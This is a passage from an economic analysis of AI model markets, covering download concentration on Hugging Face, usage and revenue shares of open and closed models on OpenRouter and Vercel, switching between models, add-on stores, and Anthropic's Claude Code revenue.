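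Fortune (2026) reported larger figures from Alibaba itself, which claimed more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen in six months and over 300,000 derived models. Six months at February's rate would come to about 920 million downloads. Faster growth may explain part of the gap, and Alibaba may have included downloads from other sites or of versions made by other developers. Fortune's figures for Google (418 million) and Meta (227 million) are not comparable with Alibaba's total because they came from Hugging Face and covered 2026 to date.

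Newcomers to open models can still rise quickly, at least if they are already famous. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, overtook those of Mistral, which had been publishing open models for much longer. Interest in most models fades soon after release. Hugging Face cites research that found engagement lasted about six weeks on average, and adds that developers who stop releasing improvements tend to lose share quickly.

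Total downloads show a very different pattern, because old models can accumulate them for years. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models in July 2026. The most downloaded was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small text model from 2021, with 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the group's total. The top ten models had 24.8% and the top 100 had 53.4%. No model from 2026 had reached the top 25 by August, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

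The Gini coefficient of downloads among Friedman's 3,000 models was about 0.78. It would rise to 0.9997 if the other two million or so models were counted as having no downloads.

The public download counts also make the whole site look more concentrated. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of models had 99.2% of downloads, whereas in the records that Longpre and colleagues used, the top 45% of models had 97.6%. A year of growth is unlikely to explain that difference. The public counts include repeated automated downloads within a day, which probably go mostly to a few old models built into widely used software. By the public counts, Friedman's 3,000 models had about 2.8 billion downloads, more than Longpre and colleagues counted for 851,000 models over five years.

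Like other software that runs in the background, these old models need almost no attention from users. A programmer chooses a model once, and the software may then load it every day for years. An old model therefore keeps its lead partly because replacing it in working software takes work, rather than because people repeatedly prefer it.

### Downloads, use and income

Download counts can also greatly understate use. A company may download a model once, keep a copy on its own servers and answer millions of requests with it. Cloud services keep copies too, and many people in China download models from another site, ModelScope. But a student who downloads a model on five different days and never gets it to work adds five downloads.

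Developers rank differently than on Hugging Face on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models and measures use by the amount of text the models process. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models processed 31.1% of the text handled by open models there and Xiaomi's processed 27.2%, according to data that Lambert and Brand present. Meta's share had fallen from 37.4% to zero in a year, even though people were still downloading and adapting its models.

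OpenRouter supplied data only on the ten most-used open models each month, so a share of zero for Meta means that none of its models made the list. A developer like Qwen, whose users are spread over many models, may also look smaller than it is. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because the service has a limited selection of models and users. Lambert and Brand conclude that the available measures agree with one another. The measures do show Chinese models rising as a group, but they differ on which developer leads.

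None of these measures shows who earns a living. Open models are free to download from Hugging Face, so downloads bring their makers no sales income. Alibaba can profit if customers run Qwen on its cloud service, and a hobbyist may receive donations or a job offer, but download records don't include these gains. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models, which only their owners can run or license, take 95% of revenue.

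The 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads are therefore winners only in the sense that people or programs downloaded them. For a hobbyist who made an adapter in an evening to draw one character, 200 downloads may be more than enough, but a company that spent millions on training a base model needs another source of income even if the model gets 200 million downloads.

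## Paid AI models and the stores built on them

Longpre and colleagues cite estimates that closed models account for 80% of use and 95% of revenue. The revenue estimate comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025. They measured use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and estimated revenue by multiplying tokens by listed prices. Closed models processed 79% of tokens but took 96% of revenue, because a token from an open model cost about a sixth as much.

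### Shares of use and revenue

OpenRouter handles about 1% of world spending on running AI models, and its users are more willing than most to try open models, as Nagle told MIT Sloan. Its data also leave out chatbot subscriptions, and including them changes the ranking of the two largest sellers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue through OpenRouter, week of September 14, 2025 | $2.70 million | $0.36 million |
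| Company revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.5 billion |
| Company revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |

In September 2025, Anthropic earned 7.5 times as much as OpenAI on OpenRouter, but OpenAI's total revenue was about 2.5 times Anthropic's. Anthropic's company-wide figures come from its share-offering filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's come from an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and its 2025 figure is calculated from the statement that revenue almost tripled in a year.

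*Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic also counts the full price of sales made through cloud marketplaces. This makes its revenue look larger than if it counted only its share. Still, cloud companies would have to keep $7 billion of the $17 billion, or about 41%, to bring Anthropic's revenue down to OpenAI's level.

The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* counts only start-ups, so its figure leaves out Google. A Menlo Ventures survey of 495 American business buyers in November 2025 put Anthropic's share of their spending on language models at 40%, but Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out.

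Newer usage data come from OpenRouter and a similar service run by Vercel, which hosts websites and apps. The table combines Nagle and Yue's results with figures from the investor Tunguz, Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*.

| | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
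|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter, June 2026 | 69% | |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 22, 2026 | 62% | |

The 80% figure for closed models' use is therefore out of date on the service it came from. Closed models' share of spending has held up much better, at about 91% on Vercel in July. Vercel's monthly figures probably understate open models, because Vercel counts only four Chinese developers that serve their own models. The figures also value every request at list price, which ignores discounts. Constellation Research warns against treating one gateway as the whole market.

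Spending is more concentrated than token use. In July, Anthropic had 30% of Vercel's tokens, DeepSeek a quarter, OpenAI 13% and Google 11%, which gives an HHI of about 0.2. But Anthropic received 65% of spending, so the HHI for spending was at least 0.42. Nagle and Yue's revenue figures for the week in September 2025 give an HHI of about 0.44.

Usage is much less concentrated among individual models than among the companies that make them. According to Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026), the most popular model between mid-August and mid-November was used by only 19% of teams. The nine models that teams most often used as their main model accounted for 48% of teams combined.

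### Concentration without scarce attention

A program can send a model a million requests without anyone reading the answers, so users' limited time explains this concentration less easily than it explains hit songs. The cost of competing is a more likely cause. Nagle and Yue write that training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Sacra, a research firm, reports in its company profile *Anthropic* that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, $27 billion, is less than three times that amount.

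That comparison exaggerates the barrier, because part of the money goes to serving customers, and a smaller company would have fewer of them. The rest is closer to what Sutton called an endogenous sunk cost, since each developer chooses how much to spend on training. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. Companies without that kind of money may also struggle to get enough chips, however good their ideas are.

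But high costs have not kept rivals far behind. Nagle and Yue measured how long open models took to match the best closed model on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The average time fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. Over the whole period, the best open model trailed by about 10%. Fixed costs may therefore limit how many companies can lead, but still leave room for many to follow closely.

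Buyers pay a great deal for that small lead, partly because errors add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 61% of tasks, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 36%. If the better model costs $5 per task, the other costs $1, and repairing a failure takes $50 worth of a person's time, the average task costs about $25 with the better model and $33 with the cheaper one. If repairs cost only $10, the averages fall to about $9 with the better model and $7 with the cheaper one.

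This is Rosen's superstar effect, but with no audience involved. The effect would also explain why Anthropic collected more than 80% of spending on coding through Vercel in July while DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens. Vercel found that buyers first chose a class of model to suit the task and then compared prices within that class.

Nagle and Yue put more weight on other causes. They looked for closed models that cost more than an open model and scored no better on tests. Moving users from those closed models to the open ones would have cut average prices by more than 70%, and they estimated the savings across the whole market at $24.8 billion for 2025. Habit, brand loyalty, distrust of foreign models and the effort of comparing alternatives could all keep buyers on the more expensive models, and the study could not separate these explanations. Comparing models takes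 a developer's attention, even if using them does not. But test scores leave out much of what buyers pay for, such as reliability on long tasks, so some of the $24.8 billion may have paid for real advantages.

### New leaders, lower prices and easy switching

OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 and much less a year later. The order could change again, though recent figures show no sign of it. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $65 billion in July. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

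The lead in tokens changes hands faster than the lead in spending. Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April 2026 to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. The year before, DeepSeek's share of open-model use on OpenRouter had fallen from almost 80% to 40% as Qwen and other Chinese models grew, according to Tunguz (2025). In July, 81% of Vercel's tokens went to models that had not been on the service six months earlier. Yet Anthropic took more than 60% of spending in every month that Vercel measured. A company that keeps replacing its products can keep its lead in revenue even if each one goes out of date in months.

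Prices have fallen, but less steadily than one might expect from the number of competitors. The average price of a token on Vercel rose almost 20% in May, held steady in June and fell 13.6% in July. The whole July decline came from customers moving to cheaper models, and with June's mix the average would barely have changed.

Anthropic has cut prices too. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, equal to 5% of second-quarter revenue. Anthropic also canceled a planned increase for its Sonnet 5 model, which would have raised the price from $2 to $3 per million input tokens. But AllMind notes that Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens. A customer who moves from an older model at $3 to a newer one at $2 pays $2.60 for text that used to cost $3, saving 13% even though the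 price per token is a third lower.

Switching models is technically easy for customers of such services, and on Vercel it requires changing only one line of code. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their use between models. The heaviest workloads used more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*.

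When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned in July after a three-week suspension under export controls, its daily use on Vercel went straight back to the earlier level. Nine in ten of the teams using it that month were new to the model, replacing former users, most of whom had switched to something else.

Companies that buy directly from a developer may find it harder to leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), written for investors, argues that Claude Code has become part of customers' systems for testing and releasing software, so leaving would involve more than replacing the model behind it. Gateway users have chosen a service that makes switching simple, so data from OpenRouter and Vercel will understate this technical lock-in. However, lock-in of this kind cannot explain why customers on those gateways still spend most of their money on closed models.

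### Stores for chatbots, skills and connectors

Very few companies can train a leading model, but almost anyone can make something that runs on one. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and sometimes its own files, and a user can make one in minutes without writing code. When OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024, it announced that users had already made more than three million custom GPTs.

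About 100 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. If each of them had tried one custom GPT, the average GPT would have had about 33 users. Many makers kept their GPTs private or built them for their own work, so the figure of three million overstates how many GPTs were competing for an audience. The count of code repositories on GitHub has the same weakness.

OpenAI planned to pay American makers according to how much people used their GPTs, and it began testing payments with a small group in March 2024. Makers would then be in a similar position to artists on Spotify, because subscribers to both services pay a flat monthly fee.

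Makers also depend on the store staying open. OpenAI's earlier store, for plugins that linked ChatGPT to outside services, closed in April 2024, about a year after plugins appeared. In December 2025, OpenAI opened a directory of apps that run inside ChatGPT. A maker who had built an audience for a plugin had to rebuild it in a new format.

Anthropic has also promoted add-ons called skills, which are reusable instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task, and servers that connect a model to outside tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In December 2025, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers. Many give access to a service that their makers already sell, so a server can be worthwhile even if it earns nothing itself.

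An AI agent, rather than a person, may choose which of these add-ons to use. Human attention is then no longer the limit, but the cost of reading is, because the agent has to read about an add-on before choosing it. If each description takes 500 tokens, reading 10,000 of them takes 5 million tokens and costs $10 at $2 per million tokens, before any work begins. The agent therefore needs a shortlist, and a good add-on that isn't on it will go unused.

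A model company can also enter its customers' markets. Sacra cites a report in *Forbes* that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built one of its models on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Being able to switch models easily gives these companies some protection as buyers, but it doesn't bring back customers who prefer the model company's own product.

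### Income from every attempt

An app store that charges commission earns money when somebody buys an app, while a company that sells coding tools earns money when somebody tries to make one. In the earlier free-entry example, makers spent $100 on each of a million apps. If $60 of that $100 went to AI tools, the companies selling them would receive $60 million, whether one app took all the sales or thousands shared them.

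Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude Code, on general release since May 2025, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, over twice the rate at the start of January. Individual subscriptions to Claude cost between $20 and $200 a month, according to Sacra. A year after launch, the median subscription app in RevenueCat's data earned $72 a month, so a developer who kept a $100 subscription just to maintain such an app would pay Anthropic more each month than the app earned.

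The seller of an AI model also earns money from work that fails or is never used. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, using an AI model to read each session and judge how it ended. Novices fully achieved their aim, with firm evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. Many of the other sessions partly succeeded, and some may have succeeded without leaving such evidence. The researchers could not tell whether anyone later used the code, but Anthropic's income from those sessions did not depend on whether they did.

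Few of the Claude Code sessions were likely to lead to a new product. A quarter were mainly for building something new, about as many were for fixing code, and the rest included running software, analyzing data and writing documents. Claude Code's revenue is therefore a poor measure of what makers of new apps spend.

Small makers are also a minor source of Anthropic's total revenue. According to Sacra's summary of the filing, 74% of revenue came from 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. These customers averaged about $2.2 million each, compared with about $230 for the other 40 million or so. Some large customers may resell Claude to small makers inside their own products, so small makers could contribute more indirectly.

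Model companies also benefit when products succeed. Usage-based charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. An app that calls Claude whenever a customer uses it can generate these charges for years, but an abandoned app generates them only while someone is making it. Makers who give up also cancel their subscriptions, so income from failed attempts lasts only as long as people keep trying.

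Selling the tools is also risky. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing. It must pay $69.8 billion of its spending commitments in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.
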